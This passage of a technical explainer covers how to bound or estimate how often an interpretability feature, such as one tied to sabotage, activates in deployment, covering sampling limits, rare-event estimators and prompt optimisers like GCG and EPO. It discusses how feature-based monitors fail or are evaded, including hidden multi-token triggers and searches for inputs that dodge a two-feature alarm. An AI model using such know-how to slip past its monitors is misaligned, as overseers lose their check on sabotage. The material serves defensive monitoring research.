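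| Scan with no activations | Tokens scanned | Upper limit on the rate | Activations allowed per trillion tokens | Activations allowed per year at the parcel company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as Neuronpedia's | 2.1 million | 1.4 in a million | 1.4 million | 5,200 |
| Same size as Templeton and colleagues' | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300,000 | 1,100 |
| Same size as Voita and colleagues' | 20 million | 1.5 in 10 million | 150,000 | 550 |
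| Large scan | 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion | 300 | 1 |

A scan of 10 billion tokens would be reassuring for the parcel company, which could investigate one activation a year. The larger service could still have 300 activations per trillion tokens, which is too many if each one might accompany an act of sabotage. In general, a deployment of *N* tokens could have up to 3*N*/*n* activations on average. If the scan is as large as the deployment, that limit is three activations, and lowering it to one takes a scan three times as large.

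Scanning billions of tokens takes a lot of compute and, if every activation is saved, a lot of storage. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting the activations of a single layer of the large open model Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Researchers who only want to know whether a feature activates can store just its highest value, but they still have to run the model on every token.

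The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to a feature that researchers chose before the scan. If they monitor 1,000 features, each with a true rate of exactly 3/*n*, about 50 will show no activations by chance, and a report that lists only those 50 will be misleading. To have 95% confidence in the limits for all 1,000 at once, researchers can replace 0.05 in the calculation with 0.05/1,000, which raises each feature's limit to about 9.9/*n*.

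### Many tokens from one document

The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A feature for accounting fraud may activate at dozens of tokens in an article about fraud and at none in a thousand recipes. After scanning the first page of a recipe, researchers learn little more about the feature from the second page.

Suppose the parcel company scans 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and finds no activations. If the tokens were independent, the limit would be 3 in 10 million. But suppose the feature activates on 100 tokens in every document where it activates at all. The scan then contains only 10,000 independent draws, so up to 3 documents in 10,000 could activate the feature. A tenth of the tokens in those documents would be active, which gives a token rate of 0.0003 × 0.1, or 3 in 100,000. This is 100 times the limit for independent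 tokens.

By the same calculation, if a document that activates the feature does so at *c* tokens on average, the limit on the token rate is 3*c*/*n*, as if the scan had covered only *n*/*c* tokens. However, nobody can measure *c* for a feature that has never activated.

Counting documents instead of tokens solves this problem. With no activations in 10,000 independent documents, the company can state that at most 3 documents in 10,000 activate the feature, whatever the value of *c*. If its customers' conversations resemble those documents, up to three conversations a day could contain an activation. Copies of the same news story, or many pages from one website, are not independent either, so the company should count each such group once.

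Short excerpts from many documents give more independent draws than whole documents do for the same amount of computation. With 10 million tokens, the company could scan 10,000 whole documents or 78,000 excerpts of 128 tokens. But scanning excerpts doesn't test how the feature responds later in a long text, which is one of several ways a scan can differ from deployment.

### When the corpus differs from deployment

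*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed how much the choice of text can matter. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the strongest examples from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

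These neurons were active on every dataset, so the experiment doesn't directly test a claim of inactivity, but one of its measurements comes close. For each neuron and each pair of datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the ten highest activations, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten of the highest activations on one dataset were higher than any activation on the other. With a threshold between the two ranges, the neuron would count as inactive on one dataset and active at least ten times on the other.

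A mixed corpus reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and checks how many of them supply each neuron's strongest examples. A report of inactivity could similarly give a separate limit for each kind of text. Each limit would be higher because it rests on fewer tokens. If 10 billion tokens come equally from ten sources, the limit for each source is 3 in a billion instead of 3 in 10 billion.

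No amount of scanning helps with text that the corpus lacks. If a share *u* of deployment text is of a kind that never occurs in the corpus, the upper limit on the deployment rate is

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

With 10 billion tokens scanned and *u* at 1%, this is almost exactly 1%, because the feature might be active on all of the missing text. Scanning another 10 billion tokens from the same corpus would barely change it. Text that is in the corpus but too rare causes a milder version of the same problem. If threats of legal action make up one document in 100,000 in the corpus and one in 100 of the parcel company's messages, a feature that responds only to such threats will activate 1,000 times as often in deployment as in the scan.

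Chats and agent transcripts may well be missing from the scanned text. An agent's transcript can contain tool outputs, error messages and the model's own earlier reasoning, and a corpus of web pages contains little text like this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other kinds of text on which interpretability methods need testing: system prompts, malicious prompts, gibberish, strings known to make models behave strangely, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Few of these would be common in an ordinary corpus, but a deployed assistant may receive all of them.

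Scans of short excerpts can also miss features that activate only in long contexts. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Qwen3-4B lists a context size of 8,192 tokens, but its examples come from excerpts of 128. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that activate only at certain positions in a text, regardless of its content. A neuron of this kind that activates only after position 1,000 would look dead in any number of 128-token excerpts but would activate in every long conversation. Researchers can test for this with only a few long texts.

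The hardest difference to allow for is that users choose what to send. Suppose the feature's natural rate at the parcel company is practically zero until a customer finds a message that activates it and posts the message online. If 100 people try it the next day, 1% of that day's conversations will activate the feature. Even a perfectly random sample of the company's earlier conversations could not have predicted this, because it would contain only what customers sent before they knew about the message. Such messages don't have to appear in a corpus first. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some text written to activate neurons did so more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

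### Why sampling is still worth doing

Even so, random sampling can put an upper limit on how often the feature activates, which prompt optimisation and red-teaming cannot do. An optimiser may fail to find an activating input because none exists or because it got stuck, and a red-teamer may fail because the hypotheses were wrong. Neither failure translates into a rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to succeed if activating inputs existed. With random sampling, this probability follows from the activation rate and the number of independent draws. The limit of 3/*n* requires no assumptions about what the feature means, whether its label is correct or how its activations are distributed, but estimating rates well below 1/*n* does require such assumptions.

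Sampling is also efficient for testing many features, because one pass through the text gives results for the whole dictionary, whereas a prompt optimiser has to start again for each feature.

The parcel company's own conversations are a better source of text than any public corpus, because a random sample of them includes agent transcripts, long contexts and pasted error logs in their actual proportions. To support the claim that fewer than one conversation in a million activates the feature, the company would need about 3 million independent conversations without an activation. At 10,000 a day, collecting them would take 300 days, and the company would have to assume that its customers' behaviour and the model stayed the same afterwards.

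## Estimating activation rates too low to sample

A sample of *n* conversations with no activations can't support a limit below 3/*n*. With 300 days of conversations, the parcel company could support a limit of one activation in a million, but a limit of one in a billion would take more than 800 years. Several research groups have tried to estimate such low probabilities from far smaller samples, either by making the rare event more common in a controlled way or by extrapolating from events that come close to it.

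Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how likely a small language model is to choose a particular next token when its input is random. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and fragments of Python code. They drew the tokens in every distribution independently from known frequencies. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution to get reference probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 inputs, which is too few for plain sampling to be useful.

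To apply the same methods to a feature, we replace the event "the model chooses this token" with "the feature's activation is above *t*". The two events are mathematically similar. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the final internal state, and chooses the token with the highest one. A TopK dictionary with *k* = 1 likewise activates only the feature with the highest pre-activation. A JumpReLU feature is simpler because its pre-activation only has to exceed a fixed number. Wu and Hilton measured outputs, as did the 2026 papers that build on their work, so we are inferring that the methods transfer to features. Wu and Hilton also looked only at the last position of each input, whereas an inactivity claim covers every position.

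### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the feature activates more often, then corrects for the change. Each activating input *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is its probability in the reference distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the new one. Inputs that do not activate the feature count as 0. The average over all sampled inputs is an unbiased estimate of the activation rate under the reference distribution.

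Suppose a feature activates only on messages that begin with "ledger quiet", and each of these words has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in its position. The true rate is then one in a million. The parcel company draws 10,000 messages from a distribution in which each word has a one in 10 chance instead, so about 100 messages activate the feature. Each of those has a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 1/10,000, so their weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing this total by the 10,000 messages drawn gives an estimated rate of about one in a million. A plain sample of the same size would have a 99% chance of containing no activations.

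The difficulty is choosing *q* without knowing what activates the feature. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to score each possible token at each position by how much it would raise the target's logit on average. It then makes high-scoring tokens more common:

*q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ∝ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) · exp(*s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)/*T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score at position *i*, and a lower *T* makes the tilt stronger. The scores depend on the inputs drawn so far, so the method alternates between drawing a batch and updating the scores. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that is likely only when the last two tokens are the same.

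Their second method takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the replacement using a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit each input *x* in proportion to *p*(*x*) · exp(*M*(*x*)/*T*), where *M*(*x*) is the target's logit on *x*. The method discards the first third of the walk because the early steps still depend on the starting point.

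For a feature, *M*(*x*) would be the pre-activation rather than the activation, because the activation and its gradient are both zero on almost every input.

Both methods have to find activating inputs. Each input they find also gives the company a counterexample to any claim that the feature never activates on a set of inputs that includes it. If they find none, their estimate is zero, whatever the true rate is.

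### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs through the model, fits a distribution to the internal states or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the event would occur. It doesn't need an input that activates the feature. Wu and Hilton illustrate this advantage with a model that turns its input into a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

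The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, starts from 65,536 internal states taken just before the output. It splits each state into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This gives 4.3 billion synthetic states, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

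Recombining states in this way is valid if the two parts are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When Wu and Hilton ran it with many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

Any extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose the highest pre-activation in a message averages −6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a cut-off of 1.5 is five standard deviations above the average. If the values follow a normal distribution, one message in 3.5 million activates the feature. If they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and the same average and standard deviation, the rate is one in 1,500. Most of the data lie near the middle of the distribution and provide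 little evidence about which tail is right.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that depends on *r*, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = *r* − ln *r* − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance-sampling methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted formula that turns zeros into small positive numbers. After this adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat recombination, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The random walk did best on the two larger models, where Wu and Hilton think combinations of tokens matter more.

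Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in deployment. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their best estimate. They also add their own method, based on multilevel splitting. The table shows average losses on the four-layer model. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

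| Method | Wu and Hilton, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu, both errors about equally costly | Parulekar and Liu, underestimates costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined internal states | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Normal fit | 2.48 | – | – |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.62 | – | – |
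| Multilevel splitting | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, importance sampling falls from first place to last because some of its estimates are zero. Splitting does best when the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, and recombination does best when the score penalizes underestimates more, because recombination tends to overestimate. Part of the change comes from an error in the original recombination code, which Parulekar and Liu corrected. The reference values are also noisy, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model under the symmetric score.

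When claiming that a feature is inactive, underestimating its activation rate is the more dangerous error. This favours recombination, which tends to overestimate the rate but can still underestimate it. Unlike the 3/*n* limit, none of these estimates has a known chance of being wrong.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. If *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*₆ are increasing levels of the pre-activation *z*, and *L*₆ is the cut-off, then

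P(*z* > *L*₆) = P(*z* > *L*₁) × P(*z* > *L*₂ | *z* > *L*₁) × … × P(*z* > *L*₆ | *z* > *L*₅)

Suppose the parcel company's feature has a cut-off of 1.5. The company runs 1,000 random messages, records the highest pre-activation in each, and keeps the 100 messages with the highest values. The lowest of these 100 values, −4, becomes the first level. The company then makes 900 new messages by altering the 100 it kept, a little at a time. When deciding whether to accept a change, it considers how common each wording is in the reference distribution, and it rejects any change that takes the message's highest pre-activation below −4. The company now has 1,000 messages at or above the first level, and the lowest value among the top 100 becomes the second level.

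| Level | Pre-activation | Share of the previous group that passes | Estimated share of all messages | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | −2.6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,900 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 4,600 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 5,500 |

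The company has estimated a rate of one in a million from 5,500 runs. If the messages at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to match that precision. The actual error is larger because altered messages resemble the ones they came from.

The pattern of 1,000 runs followed by 900 per level comes from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method needs only a model's responses, so they could use it on commercial models. They generated each prompt by using a second model to turn 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, which let them alter the prompt by changing the numbers slightly. One event they studied was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and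 20,000 tokens. They estimated the probability at about one in 3,000 from 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4, they estimated it at 1.3% from 1,900 runs.

These figures are for artificial prompts, not prompts from users. Using a different second model, which also changed the prompts, changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In four configurations, the average estimate agreed with plain sampling, but only at moderate probabilities. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

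They also warn that tied scores can bias the estimates. Ties would be a serious problem if the company used the feature's activation as the score, because nearly all messages would score zero. With JumpReLU, the company can avoid this by using the pre-activation instead. With TopK, a high pre-activation may not be enough to activate the feature, so the score should be the gap between the feature's pre-activation and the *k*th largest pre-activation among the other features.

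Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to internal states instead of texts. They kept 2,000 states at a time and set each level so that about 40% passed, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. States are easier to search than text because they can change by arbitrarily small amounts. But the search may reach states that no text produces, so it could estimate a feature's activation rate without finding an input that activates it.

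The method also relies on a fitted distribution to determine which states are plausible, and a poor fit can ruin the estimates. In a test with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when Parulekar and Liu assumed normal distributions, compared with 8% when they used their usual Student-t distributions. On the two-layer model, each estimate took about 400 seconds, while recombination took just over one second.

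### Rates in text that the model writes

A safety argument may concern what happens inside a model while it writes, for instance whether a sabotage feature activates during a long task. In that case the prompt may be fixed, and the variation between runs comes from the random choice of each output token.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to this case. The method generates many responses to one prompt in parallel and pauses at set points to sort the unfinished responses into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations by copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Each response has a probability weight, which the method adjusts so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the responses in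 which it occurred, and this estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed.

The choice of groups still determines whether the method is useful. One test estimated the probability that a 33-million-parameter story model would continue a story in a toxic way, which was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ based on more than a million plain samples. The best version grouped responses by the model's internal states at first and by a toxicity score later. Its estimates averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, and it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. An unbiased method can therefore give estimates that are too low in nearly every run, with a few large overestimates raising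 the average to the correct value.

For a feature, the method could sort unfinished responses by pre-activation, which is available at every pause. The method would also let the company lower its threshold after sampling. When Liu and colleagues reused their samples with a lower toxicity threshold, the versions that used internal states gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Estimates from two methods that had tuned their sampling to the original threshold were off by about 60%.

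In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) return to importance sampling, with a second language model as the new distribution. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They then sample from the copy and weight each text by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in the output. For single-token events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

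That precision would be enough to tell one activation in a million from one in a billion. The main danger is that the copy learns only some of the ways to produce the event. If a feature activates on both forged invoices and deleted logs, and the copy generates text only about invoices, nearly every sample will leave out the deleted logs. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the error will not be detectable from the weights in the sample.

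### Extrapolating from the highest observed values

Importance sampling requires the probability of each input, and splitting requires a way to alter inputs that preserves their distribution. The parcel company has neither for its customers' messages. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution, but this would estimate the feature's activation rate on the generative model's text rather than on the customers' messages.

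Another approach is to extrapolate from the highest values in a sample of real messages. Parulekar and Liu describe a similar method from *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). For each query in a test set, the method starts with the probability that the model produces a harmful behaviour when it answers the query repeatedly. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows when the model receives many more queries.

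For the company's feature, the extrapolation would use the highest pre-activation in each message. Suppose that in a million messages, 1,000 are above −3, 100 are above −2 and 10 are above −1. The count falls tenfold each time the threshold rises by 1. If this pattern continues, the share of messages above the cut-off of 1.5 is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻²·⁵, or about one in 32 million.

The estimate is sensitive to the few highest values. If only five messages had been above −1, the last step would have divided the count by 20, and continuing at that pace would give an estimate of one in 360 million. A count that low would occur by chance about 7% of the time when ten are expected. Plotting the counts on a logarithmic scale shows whether the decline is steady within the sampled range, but the sample does not show whether it stays steady up to the cut-off.

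### Triggers with no intermediate levels

All of these methods assume that inputs below the threshold contain information about inputs above it. This is reasonable for a feature that responds a little to talk of auditors, more to missing records and most to hiding records, but not for a feature with an exact trigger. Suppose the company's feature has a pre-activation of 4 on any message that contains a certain eight-token reference code, and about −6 both on ordinary messages and on messages with only seven of the eight tokens in place.

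Splitting would still find messages at −4 and −2.6, because pre-activations vary for other reasons. But those messages would be no closer to containing the code, so the search would either stall or reach the cut-off without finding the code, which its estimate would then leave out. Gradients may not point to the code either, so importance sampling could return zero. Sorting unfinished responses by pre-activation would work no better than grouping them at random, which returned zero in 91% of runs. Yang and colleagues allow the score that guides a search to differ from the event itself, but the score must still be informative on texts where the event does not occur. Extrapolation would produce an estimate from the ordinary variation around −6, so the estimate would be the same if the code did not exist. Researchers can measure how often searches miss multi-token triggers by planting some.

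How much this matters depends on the claim. If eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have to match the code, the chance of a match at any given position is 10⁻⁴⁰, so an estimated rate of zero is close enough. But the same estimate is badly wrong if one customer in 100,000 still quotes the code from an old form.

An estimated rate can also go out of date when users start to send different messages. Wu and Hilton suggest handling this by choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive. In principle, an estimated rate could then be evidence that a feature never activates. But if every ten-token string has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a feature that activates only on one such string has a rate of 10⁻⁵⁰, which an estimator would have to distinguish from zero. Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Yang and colleagues could check their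 methods only down to probabilities of around 10⁻⁹.

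## Optimising prompts to activate a chosen feature

Prompt optimisation searches for an input that gives the feature the highest possible pre-activation, usually by changing one token at a time. Unlike an estimate of the activation rate, this search can ignore how common each input is, because it only needs to find one counterexample.

### From pixels to tokens

The method comes from work on image models, where researchers call it feature visualisation. An image is an array of numbers, so they can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter a feature's activation, adjust all the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Without extra terms that reward smooth images, the result is usually noise. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit whose strongest dataset images could suggest that it responds to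 clouds against the sky. The optimised image shows that it responds to fluffy things, including ropes. Someone who relied on the dataset might have wrongly claimed that the unit is inactive on all pictures without clouds.

A prompt can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because no token lies 1% of the way from "ledger" to "quiet". Some early attempts got around this by optimising embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, and then replacing each optimised embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) that the feature's activation can be low after this replacement.

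### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, works with real tokens throughout. It uses gradients to pick token swaps that might help, then tests them.

Cardoso and colleagues explain how a gradient can exist for swapping one token for another, even though the change is abrupt. They represent each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding and, unlike looking up a row in the table, has a gradient. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the feature back to the input, can therefore estimate how placing each token at each position would affect the feature. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is a million estimates.

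If *g* is the gradient of the pre-activation *z* with respect to the embedding at one position, then

estimated change in *z* = *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old)

where *e*_old and *e*_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. With embeddings of only two numbers, suppose that *g* is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0.5, 0.5). Swapping in "ledger", with an embedding of (1.5, 0), changes the embedding by (1, −0.5), so the estimated gain is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

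The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore picks a position at random, draws some replacements from the tokens with the best estimates there, and runs each resulting prompt through the model. It keeps the best prompt and repeats. Cardoso and colleagues drew 32 replacements per round from the top 512 tokens.

They also checked the gradient's estimates on 50 SAE features by recording which swaps actually raised the activation. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Many other helpful swaps had poor estimates, particularly those that inserted punctuation or formatting tokens. GCG can therefore miss an activating string that is only one swap away.

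### Starting from an activation of zero

As in rate estimation, the target should be the pre-activation, which has a gradient even while the feature is inactive. If GCG targeted the activation, all million estimates would usually be zero at the start, and the tested prompts would tie as well. The parcel company's auditor feature has a cut-off of 1.5, so a swap that raises the pre-activation from −6 to 1.4 would score the same as one that lowers it to −9, and the search would be no better than random guessing.

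Shabalin and colleagues used the dot product of the internal state and the feature's decoder direction as their target. This is close to the pre-activation but leaves out the constant that the encoder adds. Leaving out the constant doesn't change which prompt scores highest, but the decoder direction can differ from the encoder weights that determine the activation, so a prompt with a high score might still leave the feature inactive. Anyone using such a target has to run the final string through the full encoder before calling it a counterexample.

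In TopK dictionaries, whether a feature activates also depends on the pre-activations of the other features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) take gradients from the pre-activations but choose between the tested prompts by the feature's rank among all features.

Optimisers can also target two features together. Shabalin and colleagues searched for a prompt that would activate a feature for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman on the same token, after failing to write one by hand in a few minutes. They added an offset to both values, so that a feature whose value was slightly below zero still had a gradient, and combined them in a way that favoured raising both over raising only one. The search worked only when they gave almost no weight to readability. Testers could use such a joint search to look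 for inputs that evade Grosse's two-feature alarm rule.

### Trading activation against fluency

GCG's prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which gives each prompt *t* the score

*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − λ · *CE*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the feature's activation, *CE*(*t*) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy, and λ is the amount of activation that the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by 1. The best λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at the same time:

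1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use gradients of the whole score to list the 512 most promising tokens at each position, and make 32 variants by swapping one token.
3. Run all 256 variants through the model. For each λ, keep the variant with the highest score. The same variant can win for several values of λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, the best for a randomly chosen λ, and continue from there.

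A run tests about 77,000 prompts, or slightly under a million tokens. It took around 200 seconds on one GPU for Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

The output is a frontier, a set of prompts in which no prompt beats another on both activation and fluency. The table shows four prompts from the frontier for one Pythia neuron, with scores calculated from the published activations and perplexities.

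| Prompt | Activation | Mean cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.4 | −3.8 | −11.3 | −37.5 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap | 2.54 | 4.37 | 2.1 | −1.8 | −10.6 | −41.2 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.1 | −1.6 | −14.2 | −58.4 |
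| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.5 | −5.3 | −29.2 | −112.9 |

Each prompt has the highest score for one value of λ, so a single run can test several claims. Suppose someone claims that this neuron's activation never exceeds 3. The last two prompts refute the claim if it covers all token strings. If text counts as fluent below a cross-entropy of 5, as at the parcel company, no prompt on the frontier refutes the claim for fluent text. But 12-token extracts from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as ordinary. With that limit, the claim is also false for fluent text, because another prompt on the frontier has an activation of 3.93 and a cross-entropy of 5.57.

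Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". EPO found misspellings like "exmaple", which they would otherwise have had to scan a large dataset to find, and combinations like "example f.ie.", which hardly anyone would write. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

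EPO did less well against a corpus when the target was a random direction in the residual stream. With no limit on cross-entropy, it reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens, but among prompts with cross-entropy below 6, the scan found slightly higher values. So a large scan may be as hard a test as an optimiser for a claim about fluent text.

### ContextBench and the features it leaves out

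In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of activating SAE features. They chose 205 features from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. To compare features with different scales, they divided each activation by the feature's maximum in a training corpus, so a value above 1 means that a text activated the feature more strongly than anything in that corpus. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, with the lower limit set because texts below 3 often repeat the same word. Cross-entropy is a reasonable stand-in for fluency here, because it agreed closely with ratings from five people in a separate check on 80 texts.

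Two variants of EPO, intended to improve it, use other models. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks it for more natural texts that might activate the feature strongly. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. Both methods can change many tokens at once, which ordinary EPO cannot.

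For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote texts on its own, based on the feature's public description and its strongest corpus examples.

| Method | Beats the best corpus example | Beats EPO | Average normalised activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | – | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 57% | 3.6 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 60% | 3.8 |
| GCG | 69% | 6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Best corpus examples | – | 4% | 0.9 |

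The corpus examples activated 81% of features more strongly than GPT-4o's text did, even though GPT-4o had seen those examples. This was partly because some feature descriptions were misleading. One feature responded mostly to the digit "1", but its description did not make this clear, so GPT-4o wrote about the wrong thing. EPO avoided this problem because it did not use descriptions. For another feature, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

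The win rates are more reliable than the averages. One corpus example has a normalised activation of 35, which should be impossible if the divisor is the true corpus maximum, so some of the divisors are probably too small. This doesn't affect the win rates, because the divisor is the same for every method. The two new methods have only a small advantage over EPO, and the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist is 47% to 66%. The results seem to come only from the 102 Gemma features, and GPT-4o wrote texts in the permitted fluency range for 75 of them.

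The main limitation for inactivity claims is the choice of features. Graham and colleagues left out features that are active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because results for features that may never activate are hard to interpret. That was sensible for a benchmark, but inactivity claims concern these rarely active features. A feature at the lower limit is active on one token in 100,000, so a scan of 10 million tokens would find it active about 100 times. The 95% therefore measures how often EPO reaches a higher activation than examples a scan had already found, not how often it can activate a feature that a scan has missed. ContextBench's separate task with planted triggers comes closer to testing the latter.

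### Getting stuck

All these methods can stop at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though a much better prompt exists. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Inserting either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never inserts both.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, each time from a different random starting prompt, and the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, the neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, so 5 would be a natural threshold. Someone who had done only the run that peaked at 2.4 would have reported that the neuron stays well below that threshold.

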